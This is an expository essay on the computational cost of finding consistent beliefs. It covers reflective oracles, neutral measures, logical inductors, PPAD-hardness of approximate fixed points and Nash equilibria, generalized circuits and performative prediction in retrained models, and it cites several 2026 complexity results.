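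Bayesian players can fail to reach equilibrium if they do not know the game. The 2016 paper gives an example in which two players repeatedly play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. Player 1, who wins if the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always chooses heads. Player 2 wins a third of the time and would win two-thirds of the time by always choosing tails. But each player starts out nearly certain that after any departure from their own pattern they will never be rewarded again, so neither tries anything else.

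Thompson sampling avoids this trap. A player chooses a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a long stretch before choosing again. This leads the player to try actions that a Bayesian who always maximized expected reward might avoid forever. With some limit-computable strategies of this kind, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response converges to 1 in every computable game and for every ε > 0. The initial weights of the hypotheses must be computable and add up to 1, because otherwise the random choice may never finish.

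Foster and Young argued in 2001 that such learning is usually impossible if nature adds a small random amount to each payoff. A rational player randomizes in matching pennies only if heads and tails seem exactly equal in value, and adding random real numbers to the payoffs almost never leaves them exactly equal. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their games exclude arbitrary real perturbations. They add that the oracle can make an exact tie possible by filling in the missing outputs of programs that never stop, which adjusts the players' beliefs. The reply is consistent, but it means the oracle does much more than report what the players would have believed anyway.

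A player who follows a limit-computable strategy and must move by a deadline has only a provisional probability to act on, and there is no general bound on its error.

### A reflective assignment with a formula of its own

The original reflection principle was about an undefined symbol P. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat, gives a formula that defines a probability assignment. This assignment is correct, to within any margin, about its own values as the formula defines them.

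No program can calculate such an assignment, and this would be true even without self-reference. Suppose a program could calculate some coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic. If an ordinary program M outputs 1, then "M outputs 1" is a theorem, so it has probability 1. If M outputs 0, the negation of that sentence is a theorem, so the sentence has probability 0. We could then build the sorting program S by calculating these probabilities to within 1/3, but S cannot exist.

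With a device that solves the halting problem, the construction takes two steps. Let T be the theory whose theorems the assignment must believe.

In step 1, we look for a proof in T that the formula does not produce some finite pattern of values, such as a probability between 0.2 and 0.3 for a particular sentence. If we find a proof, we output values that fit the pattern. T can prove what this calculation outputs, so it would then prove both that the formula produces the pattern and that it does not. So if T is consistent, the search never succeeds, and T cannot rule out any finite pattern.

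If T could prove something specific about the formula's values, an assignment with different values might have no permitted output, and then Kakutani's theorem would not apply.

In step 2, we write down axioms stating that an assignment is coherent and right about the formula's values. These axioms are consistent because a fixed point exists. We then go through all sentences in order, adding each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already added. The finished list places each probability in ever narrower intervals, and we output the number they converge to. If the list puts a probability infinitesimally above 0.3, we output 0.3.

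A limit-computable reasoner can do all this without the halting device. It assumes, until it finds a proof otherwise, that the search in step 1 will fail and that each sentence it adds is consistent with the others.

The drawback is that T proves very little about the assignment. If T is strong enough, it proves that the consistency of T implies that the assignment is coherent and reflective. But every reflective assignment gives probability 0 to the statement that it is itself coherent and reflective, so this one also gives probability 0 to the consistency of T. It gives probability 1 to each of T's axioms and also to the statement that they lead to a contradiction. Both can be true only in nonstandard models, where the length of the proof of the contradiction is greater than every standard natural number.

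One reader of the post was not troubled that T proves so little, because the assignment could learn about itself by updating on observations. The reader thought the next step was to find a weaker reflection principle that an assignment could satisfy while also giving it positive probability.

### Neutral measures

In 1976, Leonid Levin studied the related problem of whether there can be a probability measure over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s such that no sequence is evidence against it. A test expresses this evidence as a score for each sequence, which may depend on the measure. The average score under the measure must be at most 1, so high scores must be improbable. If the measure describes a fair coin, a test can give the sequence 000… an infinite score, because its first n digits have a probability of only 1/2ⁿ. A measure is neutral if no sequence scores above 1 on a universal test,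 which combines all the tests that a program can carry out.

Levin proved that neutral measures exist. The argument for finitely many sequences resembles Border's proof of Brouwer's theorem. However probability is divided among the sequences, their average score is at most 1, so some sequence with positive probability scores at most 1. We label each division with such a sequence. Sperner's lemma and compactness then give a division for which every sequence scores at most 1, and compactness extends the result to all infinite sequences.

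Under a neutral measure, no test can give any sequence an unlimited score, even a sequence chosen by someone who knows the measure. Such a measure cannot be computable. If it were, a program could use it to always output a digit with a probability of at most 0.6, and a test could give the resulting sequence an unlimited score.

Adam Day and Joseph Miller later proved that any device that can find an infinite path in every infinite computable tree can also compute a neutral measure. Some limit-computable devices can find these paths, so some neutral measures are limit-computable.

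### Why a logical inductor is computable

A logical inductor avoids these obstacles because each day the market maker only has to find prices that keep the combined trader's possible gain small enough. This is like finding a point that the map barely moves, which a search can always do. The prices need not be near an exact fixed point, and the next day's prices can be close to a different one.

The limiting prices are coherent and give every theorem probability 1, so no program can calculate them, by the argument about the sorting program. The inductor calculates each day's prices, but it cannot in general calculate how far any of them is from its limit. A neutral measure has to withstand every test from the start, while the inductor only has to keep each efficient trader from making unlimited gains in the long run.

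The table compares the constructions.

| Construction | What the proofs establish | Kind of reasoner | What a computable reasoner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point of a computable continuous map | An exact fixed point always exists, but some maps of the square have no computable one | Idealized; limit-computable versions exist | Exactness in general: a search finds points that barely move, which may be far from any fixed point |
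| Assignment that obeys the reflection principle | It is coherent and right about its own values to within any margin | Idealized; a limit-computable version exists | Coherence, because no computable assignment is coherent and certain of every theorem of arithmetic |
| Reflective oracle | It gives consistent answers about all programs that consult it | Idealized; a limit-computable version exists | Answers about all programs at once |
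| Agents that share a reflective oracle and use Thompson sampling | They approach best responses in every computable game | Limit-computable | The guarantee for every computable game, since no computable agent can allow for all possible opponents |
| Neutral measure | No sequence fails its tests | Idealized; limit-computable versions exist | Protection against every test, though a computable forecaster can still pass a limited class of them |
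| Logical inductor | No efficient trader with continuous strategies makes unlimited gains | Computable | Coherence on any given day, and any general bound on how long errors last |

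## How much computation an approximate solution takes

If the response map is a contraction that halves every distance, each correction halves the error, so seven corrections bring an error of 1 below 0.01, however many probabilities the map involves. For a continuous map that is not a contraction, we can search a grid. This always finds an approximate fixed point if we know how fast the map can change, but it may take too long to be useful. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 101 points for one probability, 10,201 for two and about 10²⁰ for ten. A computer that checked a billion points a second would need about 3,500 years to search the grid for ten probabilities.

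No known general method is much better than the grid, and the proof of Brouwer's theorem gives good reasons to doubt that one exists.

### Sperner's lemma

In Border's proof for three grades, each corner of the small triangles is labeled with a grade that has positive probability there and whose probability the response map does not raise. By Sperner's lemma, at least one small triangle has all three labels.

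Any such triangle gives an approximate fixed point. Suppose we cut each side into 1,000 parts, making a million small triangles, and the map at most triples the difference between two announcements, measured by the largest difference in any one grade's probability. Within a small triangle, each probability varies by at most 0.001 and the map's output for it by at most 0.003. For each grade, there is a corner where the map does not raise the probability, so the map raises it by at most 0.004 anywhere in the triangle. The changes in the three probabilities add up to zero, so none of them falls by more than 0.008.

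The lemma restricts labels only on the edges of the large triangle. Its three main corners must carry the labels 1, 2 and 3, and any other corner on a side must carry one of the two labels at the ends of that side. Border's labels satisfy this rule. On the side between grades 1 and 2, for example, grade 3 has probability 0 and so cannot be a label.

The proof of the lemma treats each small triangle as a room, and each edge with a 1 at one end and a 2 at the other as a door. A room with all three labels has one door. A room with both 1s and 2s but no 3 has two doors, and every other room has none. Doors to the outside lie only on the side between main corners 1 and 2. The labels along that side start at 1 and end at 2, so they change an odd number of times, and the number of outside doors is odd.

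Suppose you go in through an outside door and keep walking, always leaving a room by the door you did not come in by. You can never return to a room, because it would need a third door. The walk must therefore stop in a room with only one door, which has all three labels, or go back outside through a different door. Each walk that goes back outside uses two outside doors, and no other walk uses the same two. Since the number of outside doors is odd, at least one walk stops in a room with all three labels.

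You can always tell which way is forward on the walk without knowing the rest of the route, because if label 1 is on your left at the first door, it is on your left at every door. The proof therefore also gives a method for finding an approximate solution, but the walk may pass through a large share of the rooms, and in ten dimensions there are more rooms than grid points.

### PPAD

Christos Papadimitriou turned this kind of walk into a general problem called End-of-a-Line. Its points are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. One fast program computes a successor for each point, and another computes a predecessor. We draw an arrow from u to v if v is the successor of u and u is the predecessor of v. Each point then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The string of n zeros has an arrow out and none in, so it is one end of a line. The task is to find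 any other end.

The line that starts at the string of zeros must have another end, because there are finitely many points and the line cannot loop back on itself. But if n is 100, the line may have 10³⁰ points. The two programs are short, but nobody has found a method of reading them that gives a shortcut in every case.

PPAD is the class of search problems that translate into End-of-a-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-a-Line translates into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map is PPAD-complete if a circuit describes the map and we know a limit on how much it stretches distances. A polynomial-time method for any PPAD-complete problem would give one for every problem in PPAD.

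Nobody knows whether such a method exists. One does if P equals NP, because solutions to PPAD problems are easy to check, so a proof that none exists would also prove that P and NP differ. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but Fortnow (2026) observed in *Open No More* that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer. The question was still open on 4 November, when Fortnow (2026) listed it in *Another Step Towards Optiland* among the problems that AI had not solved.

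PPAD-hardness is therefore evidence of difficulty rather than proof, and it is weaker evidence than NP-hardness, since PPAD problems could all turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ. It also concerns only the worst case. If some PPAD problems are not easy, every fast method fails on some instances of a PPAD-hard problem, but those instances may be very different from the ones a forecaster meets.

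### When the reasoner can only try beliefs out

One limit needs no unproved assumption. It applies to a reasoner who can find out how the world responds to any particular belief but cannot see why. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved it in 1989, and Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, state it in this form: with d probabilities, where d is at least 3, some maps require at least

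c((1/ε − 10)L)^(d − 2)

evaluations to find a point that the map moves by at most ε. Here c is a fixed constant, and L limits how fast the map's movement, f(x) − x, changes from place to place. With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and ten probabilities, the bound is c times 90⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. Each further probability multiplies it by 90.

The maps that prove the bound push almost every point in the same direction, and the fixed point lies at the end of a long path, so only evaluations on or near that path are useful. Randomization does not help much. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the bound that covers randomized methods and still grows exponentially with d when ε and L are fixed.

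This bound need not hold for a reasoner who has the formula or program for her response map, because she can study the map instead of only evaluating it at chosen points. PPAD-hardness concerns this version of the problem, in which the formula or program is given.

### Games and circuits

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Chen, Deng and Teng showed that this is true even with two players. The answers that a reflective oracle gives to the players of a finite two-action game form a Nash equilibrium, so a device that could supply such answers for any game would solve a PPAD-complete problem.

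For two players and a fixed error ε, searching over small sets of actions is faster than searching a grid. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that if each player has N actions, some approximate equilibrium uses only about (log N)/ε² actions for each player. Trying all such combinations takes about N^((log N)/ε²) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of N but far more slowly than an exponential in N. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, proved that no method can do much better as ε shrinks, if two further conjectures about PPAD are true.

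Chen, Deng and Teng's proof used generalized circuits, which resemble collections of sentences about one another's probabilities. Every variable has a value from 0 to 1, and a gate sets it using at most two other variables. Gates can add, subtract, copy, multiply by a constant, compare, or apply "and", "or" and "not", and they can form loops. In the approximate version, each gate may be wrong by up to ε. When the inputs x and y of a comparison gate differ by more than ε, it must output nearly 1 if x is smaller and nearly 0 if x is larger. In between, it may output anything, much as a reflective oracle may at a threshold. The probabilistic liar L is a single gate that compares its own output with 1/2. Its value must be within 2ε of 1/2, since the gate that supplies the 1/2 may also be wrong by ε.

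An approximate solution is easy to find for a single liar sentence, but can be hard to find for thousands of connected gates. Aviad Rubinstein proved that the problem is PPAD-hard when the allowed error ε is some tiny constant. In *Pure-Circuit* (2022), Deligkas and three colleagues introduced a simpler problem and used it to extend the hardness result to every fixed ε below 1/10. An error of 1/2 makes the problem trivial, because we can set every variable to 1/2. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026), Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos showed that the problem is PPAD-complete for every fixed ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every fixed ε from 1/6 up.

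The hardness proof starts from the Pure-Circuit problem, whose variables can be 0, 1 or undecided. With only "not" and "or" gates, we could leave every variable undecided. A "purify" gate prevents this. It copies a definite input to both of its outputs, and makes at least one output definite even if the input is undecided. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos build this gate from twelve ordinary ones, reading values within ε of 0 as 0 and values within ε of 1 as 1. The strictest limit on ε comes from a comparison that works only if two values differ by more than ε. Accumulated errors reduce the guaranteed difference to 1 − 5ε, so the construction works only when ε is below 1/6.

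The algorithm for ε = 1/6 starts with every variable unresolved, at 1/3, and refines the values as the gates require. Each variable changes at most three times and ends at 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 or 5/6. Once a comparison gate's output is set to high or low, later refinements never require reversing it. Finding consistent values is therefore quick for a reasoner who tolerates an error of 17 percentage points at every gate, but PPAD-complete for one who tolerates only 16.

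Finding an approximate fixed point of a set-valued map under Kakutani's theorem is also PPAD-complete, provided that a program can tell whether a point is in a permitted set and, if it is not, find a hyperplane that separates the point from the set. Filling in the jumps of a response map therefore restores the guarantee that a fixed point exists without moving the problem to a harder class.

### Points near a true solution

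All these results concern points that the map barely moves. Such a point can be far from any fixed point, as with the earlier map 0.999p + 0.001. Finding a point near a fixed point appears to be much harder. To study this problem, Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP, which covers problems whose solutions are the exact fixed points of maps built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum.

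Multiplying variables together can produce irrational solutions. If a student's chance of passing is 1 − p², where p is the probability she assigns to passing, her only consistent belief is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that finding probabilities near an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is larger than a given whole number. Two different sums of square roots can agree to many digits, and nobody has shown that this decision problem is even in NP. A map made of linear pieces, which doesn't multiply variables together, has a fixed point with rational coordinates, and finding one exactly is a problem in PPAD.

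### Weaker kinds of consistency

A reasoner might hope to reduce computation by accepting a set of points instead of a single fixed point. For example, the student with the map 1 − p can alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, which the map sends to each other. *Fixed Sets* generalizes such cycles to fixed sets. A fixed set is a finite set of points, each of which is a mixture of the map's outputs at points in the set. A fixed point is a fixed set with one member.

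The extra freedom does not help when the set has to be reasonably small and the accuracy fine. For cycles, the argument uses a map that moves each point a tiny fraction of the way towards its output under f. The points in a short cycle of this map are close together, so f moves them by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction. The steps around the cycle add up to zero, and each is the same fraction of f's movement at that point, so f's movements also add up to zero. Each of them must therefore be almost zero, which makes every point in the cycle an approximate fixed point of f. Daskalakis and his co-authors extend this to all fixed sets by using several step sizes at once. They prove that finding a fixed set is PPAD-hard when its size may grow only as a fixed power of d and its error must shrink as another power of d. For a cruder error ε, about 1/ε rounds of repeated correction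 are enough.

The same paper proves that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete when players choose their actions from a many-dimensional solid. In a correlated equilibrium, players may coordinate through a shared signal. The result is surprising because these equilibria are easy to compute in games with a short list of actions, and game theorists had generally regarded them as easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

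Calibrated forecasts take a similar amount of computation. Elad Hazan and Sham Kakade showed in 2012 that an efficient method for weak calibration would give an efficient randomized method for finding approximate Nash equilibria. Players who respond smoothly to such forecasts of one another's moves are close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds, so we could find an approximate equilibrium by simulating the game and stopping at one of those rounds. The computation becomes difficult when there are many possible outcomes, because each forecast then requires a fixed point in many dimensions.

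### Retraining a model that changes its own data

Performative prediction is a practical example of where finding an approximate solution changes from easy to hard. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants using a formula with parameters x. Applicants react to the formula, so the distribution of the bank's data, D(x), depends on x. The bank then retrains by choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on the new data. Let G map the current parameters to the retrained ones. A model is performatively stable if its parameters are a fixed point of G, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

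A single number, ρ = Lβ/α, measures how strongly the model influences its own retraining:

- L is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit.
- α is the least curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss holds the best parameters in place.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

When the loss is half the squared error, α and β are both 1, so ρ equals L and retraining is the same as repeated correction. If forecasting a bank failure with probability p makes its true probability 0.2 + 0.6p, then ρ is 0.6.

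Perdomo and others proved in 2020 that G is a contraction when ρ is below 1. Retraining then converges in a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1, retraining can fail to converge, as it does for the map 1 − p. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues asked whether stable models are then hard to find by any method or only by retraining.

Finding a model that is stable to within ε is PPAD-hard even when ρ is at most 1 + ε/0.0147, or about 1 + 68ε. A model is stable to within ε if no permitted change would reduce the loss by more than ε, as estimated from the slope of the loss at that model. For ε = 0.001, there are hard cases with ρ no greater than about 1.068.

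The proof rescales a map T whose fixed points are hard to find. It supposes that people's reactions follow g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x) for some small λ. This g has the same fixed points as T but stretches distances only slightly, so ρ is only slightly above 1. However, g moves each point only λ times as far as T does, so the answer has to be more accurate by the same factor. The excess of ρ over 1 and the error ε therefore shrink together.

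The problem is hard even with squared error and an affine reaction, where the average data are a constant plus a linear function of the parameters. Without limits on the parameters, we could find the fixed point by solving linear equations. But if each parameter must stay between 0 and 1, retraining sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. We could still solve linear equations if we knew which parameters ended at 0, which at 1 and which in between, but 50 parameters allow 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, such patterns.

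Other methods work almost up to the point where the problem becomes hard. Halpern's method averages each retrained model with the original one, giving the original less and less weight. For the map 1 − p, starting from 0.2, it produces 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.44, 0.5 and 0.457, approaching 0.5. Plain retraining alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. The table gives the main results of Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, and one by Jelena Diakonikolas from 2025. D is the greatest distance between two permitted models.

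| Strength of the reaction | Cost of finding a model stable to within about ε |
|---|---|
| ρ below 1 | Retraining takes about log(1/ε)/(1 − ρ) rounds |
| ρ at most 1 | Halpern's method takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε |
| ρ at most 1 plus a small multiple of ε⁴ | The ellipsoid method takes time polynomial in the number of parameters and digits |
| ρ at most 1 + ε/D | Diakonikolas's method takes time polynomial in 1/ε |
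| ρ up to about 1 + 68ε | PPAD-hard |

If the bank can learn about applicants' reactions only by retraining, the bound of Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis also applies, so the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed ε and a ρ only slightly above 1.

These results use ordinary straight-line distance. If we measure distance by the largest change in any one parameter, there are cases where G shrinks every distance and very accurate answers still seem hard to find. Finding them is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, a long-standing open problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games among the results in OpenAI's October release, which weakens this evidence.

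### The market maker's problem is PPAD-hard

The result about affine reactions also explains why a logical inductor is so slow. Its market maker needs prices at which the trader's possible gain is small in every world. If the trader orders Tᵢ(p) shares in sentence i at prices p, and W gives each sentence a value of 0 or 1, the condition is

Σ Tᵢ(p)(Wᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ ε for every W.

With squared error, this is the condition for a stable model. The prices correspond to the parameters, and the trader's orders correspond to g(x) − x, the gap between the average data and the current model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues rely on a 2024 theorem by Bernasconi and others, which shows that this problem is PPAD-complete for a fixed ε, even when the orders are affine functions of the prices. With their constant, it is PPAD-hard to find prices that limit such a trader's gain to about 1.5 cents. The market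 maker in *Logical Induction* has to keep the trader's gain within a limit that halves every day.

This applies to a market maker that must be ready for any trader, but many useful traders are much easier to handle. One such trader enforces a simple kind of coherence by buying the cheaper of two equivalent sentences and selling the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the difference in price. Its demand falls as prices rise, in the sense that for any two lists of prices p and q, the sum of (Tᵢ(p) − Tᵢ(q))(pᵢ − qᵢ) is never positive. When orders have this property, the ellipsoid method finds suitable prices in time polynomial in the number of sentences and digits. Hard cases require orders that rise with some prices and fall with others in a complicated way.

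### New results about the assumptions

Two results from October 2026 affect how much weight these hardness claims can bear.

The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture concerns reasoners who can accept that some of their beliefs are simply wrong. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed it in 2016, naming it after the PCP theorem, which gives a similar result for NP. It states that for some fixed ε and δ above 0, generalized circuits stay PPAD-hard even if a share δ of the gates may fail completely and the rest may be wrong by ε. In October OpenAI released a manuscript that sets out a proof of a quasilinear version, but Daskalakis and his co-authors still treat the statement as a conjecture until human experts have checked the proof. A quasilinear translation enlarges a problem by a factor of at most a power of the logarithm of its size, so a problem that takes exponential time still takes nearly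 exponential time after translation.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time method that works whenever δ, the share of gates allowed to fail, is above 1/5. It computes two assignments and keeps the better one. The first is found by ignoring at most about a quarter of the gates with two variable inputs, which splits the circuit into pieces small enough to solve by exhaustive search. The second sets every variable except the constants to 0, and can fail only on gates with a single variable input. If N₂ gates have two variable inputs and N₁ have one, the better assignment fails on at most about (N₁ + N₂)/5 gates.

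The conjecture also has consequences for markets in which each buyer accepts a slightly less than ideal purchase. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding prices for a broad class of these markets is PPAD-hard, for some fixed shortfall, if and only if the conjecture is true. If OpenAI's proof is correct, finding these prices is therefore PPAD-hard.

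The other result, a computer-checked proof from OpenAI, disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which researchers had used as an assumption for decades. The hypothesis says that solving 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-part clauses, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c above 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, times a polynomial. The saving is tiny in practice. With a million variables and logarithms to base 2, n in the exponent is divided by √log n/log log n, which is only about 1.03. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat existing solvers.

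Golowich's bound for Nash equilibria relies on a separate hypothesis for PPAD, which Golowich combines with the PCP conjecture. The combined hypothesis is that in some games with m players on each side, two actions per player and at most three neighbours per player, finding strategies that are nearly best for nearly all players takes 2^(Ω̃(m)) steps. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller by a factor of some power of log m.

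The new algorithm applies to these games. We can round each player's probability to one of a fixed number of values. Whether a player is nearly satisfied then depends on only a few bits, so the problem becomes a formula with a number of variables proportional to m. The algorithm solves it in about 2^(O(m log log m/√log m)) steps. This would refute a hypothesis that the exponent must be proportional to m, but it doesn't refute the exponential hypothesis for PPAD, because the tilde in that hypothesis allows a saving of this size. Golowich's bound therefore still depends on both conjectures. If OpenAI's proof of the PCP theorem for PPAD is correct, the main assumption left is the exponential hypothesis for PPAD.

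Golowich also used the hypothesis now known to be false to prove a bound for free games, in which a referee asks two players independent questions. The proof still works under a weaker assumption, that certain constraint problems with m variables cannot be solved in 2^(O(m^(1 − η))) steps for a fixed η above 0. The new algorithm is much slower than that, so it does not refute the weaker assumption.

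### Choosing an easier response map

A reasoner who designs her own way of deciding partly controls the response map, so worst-case hardness need not apply to her. She could make her choices respond so weakly to her beliefs that the map is a contraction. Suppose the agent in Damascus values survival at 1 and death at 0, and goes to Aleppo with probability 1/2 plus 0.45 times Aleppo's advantage over Damascus. If she expects to go with probability p, the advantage is 1 − 2p, so her response map is 0.95 − 0.9p. Repeatedly replacing p with the map's output then converges to 1/2.

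The same rule makes her ordinary decisions worse. Offered a choice between options worth 1 and 0.8, she picks the better one only 59% of the time and loses 0.082 on average. She would do better to use the weak response only where an option's value depends on what she expects to do, and to choose the best option otherwise.

Damping can also remove the belief she would most like to hold. The agent whose chance of success is 3p² − 2p³ has consistent beliefs at 0, 1/2 and 1. If she always moves to the midpoint between her chance of success and 1/2, the map becomes a contraction with a factor of 0.75, but its only fixed point is 1/2. She can now find a consistent belief easily, but she loses the belief of 1 that would have guaranteed success. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues similarly warn that forcing ρ below 1 by adding a penalty to the loss may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

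An agent using fixed-point decision theory must find the best consistent belief, not just any consistent belief. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that the corresponding problem for games, finding a Nash equilibrium with high enough payoffs, is NP-hard. An agent with many interacting beliefs may therefore have to accept the first good fixed point she finds, or design herself so that there are only a few to compare.

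A forecaster has much less control when the response comes from other people. Newspapers cannot choose how voters react to their forecasts, and banks cannot choose how applicants react to their scores, but both can measure the strength of the reaction, ρ, before deciding what to publish. If ρ is clearly below 1, retraining is enough to find a consistent forecast. If ρ is well above 1 and many probabilities are involved, no known method is sure to find one in reasonable time, although a particular case may still be easy.
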